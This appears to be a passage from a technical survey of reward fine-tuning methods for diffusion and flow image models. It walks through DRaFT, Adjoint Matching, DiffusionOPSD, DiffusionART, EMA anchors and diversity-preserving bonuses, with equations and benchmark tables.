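In the aesthetic-score experiment, DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method from the same year. But the images improved at first, then collapsed into nearly identical high-scoring pictures. Because the changes from fine-tuning are stored in LoRA weights, Clark and colleagues could scale those weights down after training to get a model between the original and the fine-tuned one. This lets users reduce the effect of excessive fine-tuning, but it doesn't correct the scorer.

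Truncation also leaves most of the rollout without a direct training signal. Because the steps share weights, training the last steps also changes the earlier ones, but the gradient doesn't account for whether those earlier changes help. In experiments by Go and colleagues, DRaFT scored higher when it trained the last three steps than when it trained only the last one, which is consistent with this concern.

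### Shorter paths back to the noise

Newer methods shorten the backward pass without limiting it to the final sampling steps. According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models*, two methods from 2026, LeapAlign and FlowBP, backpropagate through shortened or cached sampling steps.

LeapAlign builds a two-step path that can start anywhere in the generation process. A flow model can jump from noise level σ to any lower level τ by changing the latent z to z + (τ − σ)v, where v is the model's predicted velocity. For example, jumping from 0.9 to 0.4 and then to 0 would turn a high-noise latent into an image with only two network calls. The image is less accurate than one from the full sampler, so the reward gradient is less accurate too.

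Ruoyu Wang, the lead author of the FlowBP study, later led *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which introduces DVOC (distilled variational optimal control). DVOC first runs the sampler without gradients and caches every latent and velocity. The finished latent equals the starting noise plus all the velocities, each multiplied by its change in noise level. For training, DVOC recomputes three of the nine velocities at their cached latents, with gradients, and treats the other six as constants.

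The backward pass then goes through three separate network calls instead of a chain, which avoids a long product of matrices that could explode. However, the gradient leaves out how a change at one step alters the inputs to later steps. For example, if a sampler takes two steps of size 0.5 and the network outputs v = z + θ, the exact derivative of the endpoint with respect to θ is −0.75, while the cached version gives −1. Wang and colleagues found that their cached gradient does not always align closely with the full one on Z-Image-Turbo, although updates based on it still moved images toward their targets.

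### Fine-tuning as a control problem

In their basic form, DRaFT, AlignProp and ReFL keep raising the score until someone stops the training. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adjoint Matching* that neural scorers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so ignoring the pretrained model risks unwanted artefacts. Their method uses the reward gradient to train toward the reward-tilted distribution.

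They treat fine-tuning as an optimal control problem, in which a controller steers a random process toward a good outcome at the lowest cost. The process is the SDE sampler, and the control u is an extra push on the latent at each moment. The objective is to minimize

E[ ∫ ½‖u‖² dσ − r(y)/α ]

where the integral runs over the whole rollout. The first term equals the KL divergence between the rollouts of the fine-tuned model and those of the reference, given the same starting noise. The objective is therefore a version of the earlier one, with a penalty on changes to the whole rollout instead of only the finished image.

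Adjoint Matching finds the right push by carrying the reward gradient backward along a rollout. It starts with g = ∇r(y)/α at the finished latent. For each step back toward the noise, it applies

g ← g − h(2 ∂v_ref/∂z + I/(1 − σ))ᵀg

This is the adjoint equation, and g is the adjoint. At each noisy state, the training target for the velocity is then

v_ref − σ/(1 − σ) · g

The target velocity has the same form as the ideal velocity, with g in place of ∇V/α. The network learns it by squared-error regression, which treats g and the latent as constants.

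The equation has an exact solution in the earlier example, where the data are normally distributed, r(y) = y and α = 1. The adjoint starts at 1 for the clean latent and becomes (1 − σ)/((1 − σ)² + σ²) at noise level σ, which equals the slope of the value function. For real images, g differs between rollouts that pass through the same state, and the regression averages over them.

The usual adjoint equation also contains derivatives of the current control. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that these terms average to zero at the optimum, so their method omits them. Each backward step then uses only the derivatives of the reference model, which takes less computation and can reduce the random error. Omitting the terms changes the updates but not the optimum.

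### Why the sampler must forget its starting noise

The KL penalty on rollouts has a problem that the penalty on finished images does not. Fine-tuning changes the sampler's steps but not the distribution of the starting noise, so the optimal control can only reweight the images possible from each starting noise. It can't make favourable starting noises more common.

In the earlier example of two giraffe pictures, with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and α = 0.25, the tilted distribution gives the correct picture a probability of 73%. If half of the starting noises lead to the correct picture 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, tilting each group separately raises these figures to 92% and 40%, which average only 66%. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise completely determines the picture, so the probability would stay at 50%.

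The solution is to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. For the straight-line path, their schedule sets the noise strength to

s = √(2σ/(1 − σ))

This is about twice the strength that Liu and colleagues use in Flow-GRPO. It grows without limit near σ = 1, where it erases the influence of the starting noise, and falls to zero as the image becomes clean. The team changes the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero.

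Other schedules can also make the sampler memoryless, but the team proves that only this one preserves the relation between velocity and score after fine-tuning. Users can therefore fine-tune the model with random sampling, then switch to the usual deterministic sampler without changing the distribution of images. The proof assumes a perfectly trained starting model and infinitely small steps.

The experiments used the team's own flow model at 512 × 512 pixels, with ImageReward as the training reward. The table shows results with deterministic sampling after roughly equal training times. None of the table's three scorers was the training reward. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images made from the same prompt.

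| Method | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT, last step | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT, 40 steps | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Adjoint Matching, stronger penalty | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, weaker penalty | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

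Adjoint Matching's advantage on HPSv2 over DRaFT trained on the last step is within the margin of error, but it loses much less diversity. Under the same noise schedule, it outscored the ordinary continuous adjoint method on HPSv2 (24.49 against 21.34), although the ordinary method kept more diversity. The higher score suggests that the simplified regression matters as well as the schedule.

Two later methods estimate the value gradient with less computation. VGG-Flow trains the change in velocity to match a value gradient built mainly from the reward gradient at the predicted clean image. SQDF takes its gradient one denoising step later and reuses earlier samples from a replay buffer.

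### Turning the gradient into a fixed target

ReFL computes the reward gradient and updates the generator in a single backward pass, so the generator, decoder and scorer must all be in memory together. DiffusionOPSD (Zhou et al., August 2026) separates these operations. It first uses the gradient to calculate a better clean-output prediction, then trains the network to produce it. OPSD stands for on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from improved versions of its own predictions.

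1. Generate. An EMA copy of the model makes the images. From each rollout, the method stores the noisy latent z closest to σ = 0.278 on SD3.5-M, or 0.273 on Z-Image-Turbo.
2. Predict. The EMA copy's clean-output prediction at that state, y₀ = z − σv_old, serves as the anchor. At this noise level it is already close to the finished image, which limits the bias that affects such gradients at high noise.
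3. Build the targets. Starting from y₀, the method takes two steps along the reward gradient to get a positive target y₊, and two steps against it to get a negative target y₋. Each step is 5% as long as y₀, whatever the size of the gradient, so both targets stay within 10% of the anchor's norm.
4. Train. The network being trained, called the student, makes its own prediction y_θ at the stored state and moves toward y₊ and away from y₋. Both targets are constants.
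5. Refresh. After one update, the EMA copy moves part of the way toward the student, and the loop starts again.

Since every step has a fixed length, multiplying the reward by 1,000 would leave the targets practically unchanged. The same 10% limit could therefore work for scorers with very different scales. The student's backward pass does not pass through the decoder or the scorer. In a test on SD3.5-M, this reduced peak memory to 31.8 GiB, from 37.6 GiB with ReFL.

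The loss resembles that of DiffusionNFT. It forms two predictions on opposite sides of the anchor:

y⁺ = y₀ + β(y_θ − y₀)

y⁻ = y₀ − β(y_θ − y₀)

It then compares y⁺ with the positive target and y⁻ with the negative one:

ω · mean[(y⁺ − y₊)²]/γ₊ + (1 − ω) · mean[(y⁻ − y₋)²]/γ₋

The two values of γ are the average absolute errors, which the update treats as constants. The weight ω comes from the score of the finished image, as in DiffusionNFT, but it varies less. An image that scores one standard deviation above the average for its prompt gets a weight of 0.6.

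### The single-branch version

The loss becomes simpler when the method takes only one step in each direction. Let d be the step from the anchor to the positive target, so the step to the negative target is −d. Let δ = y_θ − y₀ be the student's shift from the anchor. The two errors are then

y⁺ − y₊ = βδ − d

y⁻ − y₋ = −(βδ − d)

These have the same square and the same average absolute value γ. The weights ω and 1 − ω add up to one, so the whole loss reduces to

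mean[(βδ − d)²]/γ

It reaches its minimum of zero when δ = d/β. With the standard setting β = 1, the ideal prediction is the positive target.

For example, suppose the anchor is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the reward gradient is (0, 2). A step of 10% of the anchor's length gives d = (0, 0.5), so the target is (3, 4.5). At σ = 0.278, the second coordinate of the velocity has to change by −0.5/0.278 = −1.80 to produce this target.

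The simplification also removes ω, and therefore the image's score, from the update. The scorer's gradient still determines the direction of the update, but it no longer matters whether the image scored higher than others. The rollout can therefore stop at the stored state, and each prompt needs only one image. On SD3.5-M, this version, DiffusionOPSD\*, uses 1,152 different prompts per update instead of 48 prompts with 24 images each.

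With two steps in each direction, the paths can curve differently and ω matters again. Suppose the positive target lies at (0.1, 0.48) from the anchor and the negative one at (0.1, −0.48). With β = 1, equal values of γ and ω = 0.6, the ideal shift is 0.6 × (0.1, 0.48) − 0.4 × (0.1, −0.48) = (0.02, 0.48). Most of the sideways movement cancels because it is the same for both targets.

When the student and the EMA copy are identical, the single-branch update points in the same direction as a ReFL update in which every image's gradient is scaled to the same length. The 10% limit does not affect that first update, because the division by γ cancels it, but it matters once the student has moved ahead of the copy. If d is 0.5 and the student has already shifted by 0.6, the loss pulls the student back, whereas ReFL would keep pushing it forward. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation, this pull toward a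 target near the slowly updated copy accounts for much of the improvement over ReFL.

### Scores in 20 settings

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned SD3.5-M and Z-Image-Turbo separately on each of ten scorers, giving 20 settings. Each run used 100 updates, rank-32 LoRA adapters and prompts from Pick-a-Pic. They tested each model on 200 new prompts from DrawBench, with five images per prompt. SD3.5-M ran without CFG. Each model's test score comes from the same scorer used to train it.

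| Training and test reward | SD3.5-M: DiffusionNFT | ReFL | DiffusionOPSD | DiffusionOPSD\* | Z-Image-Turbo: DiffusionNFT | ReFL | DiffusionOPSD | DiffusionOPSD\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 23.43 | 23.92 | 24.94 | 24.94 | 22.28 | 24.54 | 25.15 | 25.28 |
| CLIPScore | 0.298 | 0.308 | 0.340 | 0.327 | 0.280 | 0.313 | 0.320 | 0.314 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.336 | 0.358 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.277 | 0.380 | 0.390 | 0.386 |
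| Aesthetic | 9.11 | 12.09 | 12.08 | 12.10 | 6.07 | 9.79 | 10.74 | 10.80 |
| ImageReward | 1.46 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.37 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| HPSv3 | 13.51 | 6.18 | 15.14 | 14.79 | 11.01 | 11.32 | 15.59 | 15.51 |
| DeQA | 4.76 | 4.85 | 4.94 | 4.81 | 3.37 | 4.60 | 4.78 | 4.77 |
| AltCLIP (internal) | 0.412 | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.458 | 0.363 | 0.441 | 0.451 | 0.459 |
| Pointwise preference (internal) | 0.199 | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.166 | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
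| Pairwise preference (internal) | 0.323 | 0.290 | 0.465 | 0.463 | 0.357 | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.549 |

The best score in each of the 20 settings came from one of the two DiffusionOPSD versions. Each version beat all the baselines in 19 settings. Both exceptions were on SD3.5-M, where ReFL did slightly better than the two-branch version on the aesthetic score and better than the single-branch version on DeQA.

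Zhou and colleagues report their largest improvement over the best baseline, 44%, on SD3.5-M with the internal pairwise scorer, which compares each image with one from ByteDance's own Seedream 5.0 Pro. Outside researchers can't repeat this measurement or those made with the other two internal scorers. The team also ran the baselines itself, although it chose their learning rates on separate validation prompts and kept their official regularizers. A limit of 100 updates particularly disadvantages Flow-GRPO, which took thousands of rounds in its original experiments and reached only 21.65 on PickScore here.

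The aesthetic results show why a higher score may be weak evidence of a better image. Three methods scored above 12 on SD3.5-M, but the scorer was trained only on human ratings between 1 and 10.

Zhou and colleagues also trained SD3.5-M for 300 updates on PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 together, then evaluated the results with scorers not used in training. The HPSv3 score was 12.75 with DiffusionOPSD, 8.36 with DiffusionNFT and 4.67 with ReFL. DiffusionOPSD's lead over DiffusionNFT was smaller on ImageReward (1.51 against 1.45) and DeQA (4.40 against 4.32). HPSv3 was also built to predict human preferences, so it may miss the same flaws as the training rewards.

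The same model's unguided GenEval accuracy rose by 118%. If it started from the 0.24 that Zheng and colleagues measured, it ended at about 0.52, still below the 0.63 that CFG achieves without fine-tuning. Methods that train on GenEval itself therefore remain an easier way to improve counts and positions.

### What the training costs

Zhou and colleagues measured the computation used to train SD3.5-M with CLIPScore and Z-Image-Turbo with HPSv2.1. The table gives the GPU-hours needed to run 100 updates and to reach ReFL's final score.

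| Method | SD3.5-M: 100 updates | To match ReFL | Z-Image-Turbo: 100 updates | To match ReFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 42.5 | not reached | 327.8 | not reached |
| DiffusionNFT | 47.2 | not reached | 405.8 | not reached |
| ReFL | 47.7 | 47.7 | 102.1 | 102.1 |
| DiffusionOPSD | 28.2 | 13.2 | 149.8 | 115.0 |
| DiffusionOPSD\* | 17.9 | 7.1 | 106.7 | 96.0 |

DiffusionOPSD used 40% fewer GPU-hours than DiffusionNFT on SD3.5-M and 63% fewer on Z-Image-Turbo. It trains on one state from each rollout, while DiffusionNFT trains on many. On SD3.5-M, DiffusionNFT ran 144 backward passes through the generator on each GPU per update. DiffusionOPSD ran 16, plus 72 through the decoder and scorer.

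How much computation DiffusionOPSD saves over ReFL depends heavily on the generator. On SD3.5-M, the single-branch version matched ReFL's final score with less than a sixth of the computation. On Z-Image-Turbo, ReFL used the least computation per update. The single-branch version needed 6% less computation than ReFL to match its score, and the two-branch version needed 13% more. Both versions eventually reached higher scores than ReFL.

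### A comparison by another group

Wang and colleagues provide a partial check on these results. They retrained DiffusionOPSD, ReFL and DiffusionNFT alongside DVOC, and also included DRTune, another method that backpropagates the reward. All runs started from Z-Image-Turbo and used the same training prompts, with 576 rollouts per update. The reward combined CLIP with HPSv3++, a relative of HPSv3. After 20 updates, each model generated images for the same 1,000 Pick-a-Pic test prompts from identical starting noise.

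DVOC builds its target much as DiffusionOPSD does, with two gradient steps inside a 10% limit, but it starts from the finished latent instead of a prediction at σ = 0.27. It then trains three cached steps toward the target. Only the first two scores in the table were part of the training reward.

| Method | HPSv3++ | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic | DeQA | Q-Align quality | Q-Align aesthetics | Seconds per update |
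|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.72 | 0.2757 | 0.959 | 5.412 | 4.439 | 4.825 | 3.533 | – |
| ReFL | 12.22 | 0.2744 | 1.159 | 5.955 | 4.133 | 4.844 | 4.223 | 273 |
| DRTune | 12.70 | 0.2688 | 1.225 | 6.095 | 4.262 | 4.932 | 4.489 | 337 |
| DiffusionNFT | 2.70 | 0.2794 | 0.849 | 5.316 | 3.838 | 4.118 | 3.391 | 962 |
| DiffusionOPSD | 13.56 | 0.2782 | 1.196 | 6.101 | 4.014 | 4.886 | 4.452 | 396 |
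| DVOC | 13.79 | 0.2765 | 1.279 | 6.288 | 4.237 | 4.943 | 4.618 | 458 |

DiffusionOPSD again beat ReFL on both training rewards and on four of the five other scorers. It took 1.45 times as long per update as ReFL, close to the 1.47 times Zhou and colleagues measured, although the rewards and absolute times differed.

Both studies also found that DiffusionNFT failed on this step-distilled model. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, it finished below the untrained model on eight of ten rewards, and CLIPScore was one of the two that improved. Here, CLIP rose while HPSv3++ fell by more than half. Zhou and colleagues blame the mismatch between re-noised images and the model's large sampling steps. Because both groups saw the failure, a mistake in one group's implementation is a less likely explanation, but neither comparison separates the effect of the mismatch from the effects of DiffusionNFT's other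 features.

DiffusionOPSD's margin over ReFL is less consistent. In Zhou and colleagues' runs on Z-Image-Turbo, DiffusionOPSD raised HPSv3 by 4.42, while ReFL raised it by only 0.15. In the later comparison, DiffusionOPSD raised HPSv3++ by 6.83 and ReFL raised it by 5.50. The scorers, reward mixtures and numbers of updates all differ, so the two sets of gains are not directly comparable. But the later result shows that ReFL can learn a reward of this kind on the same generator, so the gap in the first study probably overstates DiffusionOPSD's general advantage.

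DRTune scored lower than DiffusionOPSD on both training rewards but higher on four of the five scorers outside the reward. DVOC came first among the trained models on four of those five, but it is Wang and colleagues' own method and took 16% longer per update than DiffusionOPSD. Its advantage over DiffusionOPSD does not seem to come mainly from placing the target at the finished latent, since moving the target to a prediction at σ ≈ 0.305 lowered three scores by 0.01 to 0.02 and made no clear change to the other four. The comparison used only one training run per method, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

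DeQA scores fell for every trained model, by 0.425 with DiffusionOPSD and 0.306 with ReFL. In Zhou and colleagues' joint training on SD3.5-M, DeQA rose from 3.30 to 4.40 even though it wasn't part of the reward. The starting models may explain the difference. Unguided SD3.5-M produces visibly poor images, which many kinds of training can make cleaner, while Z-Image-Turbo already scored 4.44 before training.

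## What frozen and slowly updated copies of the model do

Most reward-training methods keep at least one copy of the model besides the one they are training. Papers call these copies "reference" or "old" without much consistency, although the copies do four different jobs:

- The pretrained reference never changes, and a penalty keeps the trained network near it.
- The rollout policy generates the current batch of images.
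- An EMA training copy moves part of the way toward the trained weights at each refresh. It generates images, anchors the intermediate targets, or does both.
- An EMA checkpoint follows the trained weights in the same way but plays no part in training. It averages out some of the random error of individual updates and becomes the finished model.

One copy can do two jobs. In DiffusionNFT and DiffusionOPSD, the EMA training copy is also the rollout policy.

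| Method | Pretrained reference | Rollout policy | EMA training copy | EMA checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | KL penalty | latest weights, also used in the probability ratios | none | optional |
| DiffusionNFT | not in the basic loss | the EMA training copy | generates images and anchors targets | optional |
| RVM | optional anchor | any recent copy | optional anchor | optional |
| DiffusionOPSD | none | the EMA training copy | generates images and anchors targets | becomes the finished model |

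The checkpoint is optional for the first three methods because their losses don't depend on it. A method can also use two anchors at once. The AWM runs in *RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) use a loss that pulls the network toward an EMA copy with a weight of 1 and toward the pretrained reference with a weight of 0.003 or less. Calling this loss a "reference penalty" would be misleading because nearly all of the pull comes from the EMA copy.

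### From a KL penalty to a velocity penalty

Flow-GRPO's penalty compares the Gaussian steps of the fine-tuned model and the pretrained reference, which have means m_θ and m_ref and the same standard deviation, w = s√h. For a latent m_θ + wξ drawn from the fine-tuned model, the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two models is

‖m_θ − m_ref‖²/(2w²) + ξ · (m_θ − m_ref)/w

The second term averages zero, which leaves the scaled squared difference of means given earlier as the KL divergence. In Flow-GRPO's sampler, changing the velocity by Δv moves the mean by h(1 + a²/2)Δv in the opposite direction. Substituting this gives

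KL = (1 + a²/2)²/(2a²) · h(1 − σ)/σ · ‖Δv‖²

With a = 0.7, the constant in front is 1.58. In the earlier one-coordinate example, with σ = 0.25 and h = 0.1, a velocity of −2.6 instead of −3 gives a divergence of 0.076.

The factor (1 − σ)/σ makes the penalty for the same velocity change 81 times as large at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 0.9. Methods that train on re-noised images usually keep the squared velocity difference but choose the weight at each noise level by experiment, so their penalty no longer equals the KL divergence of the sampler's steps.

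### Stale copies and unstable ones

An anchor pulls the network toward itself in proportion to v_θ − v_anchor. If the anchor is the rollout policy and each refresh gives it an exact copy of the latest weights, this difference is zero at the first update, so a method that makes only one update per batch gets no pull from it. An EMA copy still lags behind the network after a refresh, so it exerts a pull from the first update.

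The retention η sets the size of the lag. After n refreshes, the copy's starting weights still make up a share η^n of it. At η = 0.9 that share halves after about 6.6 refreshes, and at η = 0.5 it halves after one. If the trained weights move by the same amount between refreshes, the lag settles at η/(1 − η) times that amount.

| Retention η | Refreshes until the old share is half | Steady lag, in moves |
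|---|---|---|
| 0 | immediate | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999 |

A copy that lags far behind the current model generates images that the model has already improved on, and anchoring the model to it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. If the copy has almost no lag, it repeats the model's latest errors, and those errors carry into the next training targets.

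Zheng and colleagues found that DiffusionNFT training collapsed when the copy was fully replaced by the new weights, and was impractically slow when the copy barely moved. Their default schedule starts at η = 0 and adds 0.001 per iteration up to 0.5. That schedule was unstable for text rendering, which needed a maximum of 0.999. The steady lag would be about 1,000 times longer at 0.999 than at 0.5, so the right setting for one reward can be far from the right setting for another.

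### Does the EMA copy help through its data or its pull?

An EMA copy makes the training images change more slowly and gives the network something to be pulled back to. Either effect could stabilize DiffusionNFT. Wan and colleagues argue that the stability comes from the pull, which they call restoration.

Their argument starts from DiffusionNFT's loss. Let d = v_θ − v_old be the network's distance from the copy. For one image, the loss equals

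β²‖d‖² − 2β(2r − 1) d · (u − v_old) + constant

The first term is the restoration. It doesn't depend on the reward, and it grows with the square of the distance. Without an EMA copy, d is zero at every update, which leaves only the second term. Averaged over the images that fit a noisy state, that term pushes the velocity in the direction

2g + (2q − 1)e

Here g is the covariance between r and u at that state, q is the average r there, and e is the average u minus v_old. Only the g term raises the reward. The e term is the extra term described earlier, which appears when v_old is not exact for the model's own images.

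This would explain why, in Wan and colleagues' runs without EMA, training collapsed with either of the loss's two parts alone but worked well at first with both. The part that rewards good images pushes in the direction g + qe, and the part that penalizes bad ones pushes in the direction g − (1 − q)e. The collapse is odd because both directions contain g, so either part should be enough for learning.

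The two e terms partly cancel. With q = 0.7 they are 0.7e and −0.3e, which leaves 0.4e. Centring the rewards makes q average one half over all states, but q can still differ from one half at individual states. Pure noise contains no information about which image will follow, so q is one half everywhere. As the noise falls, q approaches the r of one image and the terms cancel less completely. On this account, the remainder eventually makes training collapse unless restoration opposes it.

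Wan and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They first generated the images with the EMA copy but replaced v_old with the current prediction in the targets, and training still collapsed. They then dropped EMA, split each batch in half and made one update on each half. The second update starts from a network that the first has already changed, so it includes some restoration. This run did not collapse during the period they observed, but it learned 15.2 times more slowly.

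The first test shows that slowly changing images are not enough. It is weaker evidence for restoration, because replacing v_old also changes the e term, which then compares the current network with images from an older one. Neither test combined images from the current model with an EMA anchor, which would have separated the two explanations more cleanly.

The slowdown in the second test is harder to explain. In its second updates, the restoring force was 9.4 times smaller than the reward's force at the network's output, but its gradient on the weights was 4.9 times larger. Wan and colleagues suggest that the reward's forces at different states mostly cancel when training adds them up, while the restoring forces do not, but they leave a detailed analysis for later.

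### Restoration without an EMA schedule

DiffusionART, the method Wan and colleagues propose, avoids the e term. It computes the covariance direction G from all the images for a prompt, as described earlier, and sets the target at each state the sampler visited to v_old − G, which does not include the velocity implied by the finished images.

The method then makes two updates per batch, one on each half, toward targets it fixed in advance. Suppose G has length 1. If the first update moved the velocity 0.2 toward the target at one state and 1.3 at another, the second update moves it 0.8 further at the first state and 0.3 back at the other. Restoration therefore depends on how far the velocity has drifted at each state, and there is no retention to tune.

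A further safeguard uses the KL formula above. The second update skips a state if the divergence per coordinate exceeds 0.00001 and the update would increase it. For a step of 0.1 at σ = 0.5, this limit corresponds to a typical velocity change of about 0.009 per coordinate, less than 1% of G. The safeguard made little difference for images, where training without it worked and was sometimes slightly faster. A video run without it dropped temporarily around step 200.

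On SD3.5-M, DiffusionART learned about as fast as DiffusionNFT, even though it used the same settings for every reward and DiffusionNFT's settings were tuned for each one. DiffusionART reached the reward that Flow-GRPO had after 500 steps in 10 times fewer steps on GenEval, 5.2 times fewer on text rendering and 9.6 times fewer on PickScore. These ratios measure only early speed, because Flow-GRPO needs thousands of steps on GenEval.

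The main evidence that DiffusionART needs less tuning comes from FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model. After 500 steps, DiffusionART scored 0.968 on GenEval, compared with 0.918 for Flow-DPPO, another policy-gradient method, 0.849 for DiffusionNFT and 0.837 for a faster version of Flow-GRPO. DiffusionNFT kept its SD3.5-M settings, and those settings didn't transfer well, so it is unclear how it would have scored after retuning. Wan and colleagues also trained DiffusionART on four rewards together without trouble, whereas Ke and colleagues ran into trouble in their three-reward test.

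The version of DiffusionART with one update per batch learned quickly and then slowly got worse. Its targets contain no e term, so restoration must correct other errors too. Wan and colleagues point out that one direction shared by all the states of a prompt can't be right for each of them, and that the resulting deviations can add up.

### What the anchor adds in DiffusionOPSD

DiffusionOPSD also uses reward gradients to build its targets at states the sampler visited, so DiffusionNFT's e term does not arise there either. *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* includes an ablation that starts with ReFL and adds DiffusionOPSD's main components one at a time.

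| Version | Largest improvement over ReFL |
|---|---|
| ReFL | – |
| with normalized reward gradients | 9.8% |
| with the EMA anchor as well | 32.7% |
| with residual scaling as well | 36.5% |

Residual scaling divides the loss by its average absolute error. Adding the anchor gives the largest gain, which suggests that a slowly moving target helps even when the reward supplies an exact gradient. The percentages are maximums over several scorers, so the differences between rows only roughly show each component's share of the gain. Adding the components in a different order might also change these shares.

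The complete version reduced the spread of gradients between prompts by up to 50.5% compared with ReFL. In a separate test at the same noisy states, fixing the targets in advance without limiting their length made the spread 19.3% larger than ReFL's, so fixed targets alone did not produce the reduction. Zhou and colleagues also report little decline late in training. The two versions of DiffusionOPSD finished their single-reward runs with medians of 98% and 100% of their highest gains.

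An anchor to the pretrained reference has a different effect because the reference is never updated. Choi and colleagues compared three versions of RVM on a video generator, using the VBench benchmark. The version without an anchor had the highest total score, 84.37, against 84.17 for the version anchored to a reference with CFG. The version with the CFG reference had a higher semantic score, 78.88 against 76.29. Anchoring to a reference without CFG gave a semantic score of 76.18, no better than using no anchor. The semantic gain therefore seems to come from CFG, which the anchor teaches the network to imitate, rather than from staying close to the original model.

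### Why a velocity penalty doesn't preserve variety

In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how varied a model's images remain when it reaches a GenEval score of 0.95. They generated 64 images per prompt and computed their average distance with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. SD3.5-M scored 0.302 before reward training. Flow-GRPO reduced this to 0.155, DiffusionNFT to 0.109 and AWM to 0.095.

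Some of that loss of variety is good, since some of the original model's varied outputs had the wrong number of objects. But models with the same GenEval score differ widely in how much variety they lose, so much of the loss must be avoidable.

The usual remedy is a heavier penalty on velocity changes, which limits changes to the finished images only indirectly. Suppose the latents have two coordinates and a round normal distribution. Adding a velocity that rotates every latent about the centre changes the path to every image but not the distribution of finished images. The penalty would still increase. The upper bound from *DPOK* still holds, but it can be far above the actual divergence between the distributions of finished images.

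Even the exact KL divergence protects variety only to a limited extent. If the reference model makes ten layouts equally often and the fine-tuned model makes only one of them, the divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. With α = 0.05, this lowers the KL-penalized objective by 0.115. The fine-tuned model would still score higher on the objective than the reference if its one layout earned a reward 0.13 higher than each of the others. The ideal tilted distribution would keep the other nine layouts, but the objective penalizes their loss only weakly.

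### Scoring the group as well as the image

Passaro and colleagues add a bonus to each image's advantage that depends on the other images from the same prompt. The bonus is based on how a measure of the whole distribution, such as its distance from the pretrained model's, would change if images like the given one became slightly more common. This gives one number per image, so any method that works with black-box rewards can use it.

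Their main version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Its bonus is

average distance to the other generated images − average distance to the pretrained model's images

The first part favours images that differ from the rest of the group, and the second penalises images unlike those the pretrained model makes. Suppose three generated latents have the values 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the pretrained model's images are at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each generated latent has an average distance of 1 from the pretrained images. Their average distances from each other are 0.55, 0.5 and 0.95, and subtracting 1 from each gives bonuses of −0.45, −0.5 and −0.05. The latent at 2.0 gets the highest bonus because it is farthest from the other two.

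A second version uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of image features with those of the pretrained model. A third rewards only low DreamSim similarity within the group. Passaro and colleagues added each version to RAM, kept RAM's velocity anchor, and compared the results with RAM alone at several anchor weights. The figures below are averages of three runs on SD3.5-M at a GenEval score of 0.95. Drift is the Fréchet distance from the pretrained model's images.

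| Training | Diversity | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| RAM, anchor weight 1 | 0.163 | 132.9 |
| RAM, anchor weight 2 | 0.170 | 117.0 |
| RAM, anchor weight 3 | 0.184 | 113.2 |
| RAM, weight 2, with MMD bonus | 0.200 | 111.2 |
| RAM, weight 2, with Fréchet bonus | 0.199 | 111.0 |
| RAM, weight 2, with DreamSim bonus | 0.218 | 114.6 |

A heavier anchor helps up to a point. With a weight of 4, RAM never reached 0.95. The bonuses help more and add only 3% to 9% to the time per training step. Passaro and colleagues also report that ImageReward and PickScore stayed about the same.

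The Fréchet and DreamSim versions train on the same kinds of quantities as the two measures in the table, so the MMD version is the fairer test. Its diversity is 0.016 higher than that of the best RAM run, but its own three runs vary by about as much. The evidence is stronger at a score of 0.96, which RAM reached only with an anchor weight of 2. Diversity at that score was 0.174 for RAM, 0.196 with the MMD bonus and 0.225 with the DreamSim bonus.

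In text rendering, the anchor weight affected diversity more than the bonus did. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 increased RAM's diversity from 0.128 to 0.192 and doubled the training time. The DreamSim bonus then raised diversity to 0.224, and the MMD bonus, with a weight of 4, gave 0.197. A comparison with a poorly tuned anchor would therefore overstate what the bonuses add. The bonuses also preserve the pretrained model's biases along with its variety, since two of the three pull toward its images.

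### Bringing back images the model has stopped making

A bonus can only favour images that are in the batch. Kim and colleagues point out that training a model on its own samples narrows the range of images it produces with each round. If one kind of good picture has a probability of 10%, a group of 24 images has a 92% chance of including it. That chance falls to 38% at a probability of 2%, and to 11% at 0.5%. Once that kind of picture is missing, nothing in the batch directly supports it, and it becomes rarer still. At a probability of 0.5%, a 92% chance of including it would require about 500 images per prompt.

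RefMix starts some images with the pretrained reference model, which can bring back layouts that the trained model has stopped producing. For 18 of the 24 images, the reference runs the first step or two of the rollout, about 10% of the total, and the current model runs the rest. Switching off the LoRA adapter for those early steps gives the reference, so the method needs no second model. It also needs no extra network evaluations, and the reward and the loss stay the same.

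The finished system also uses the reference model for the first steps when it generates images for users. The table compares SD3.5-M with and without the whole procedure. Diversity is the average distance between images from the same prompt, measured in the features of DINOv3, an image-recognition network, so the values cannot be compared with the DreamSim figures.

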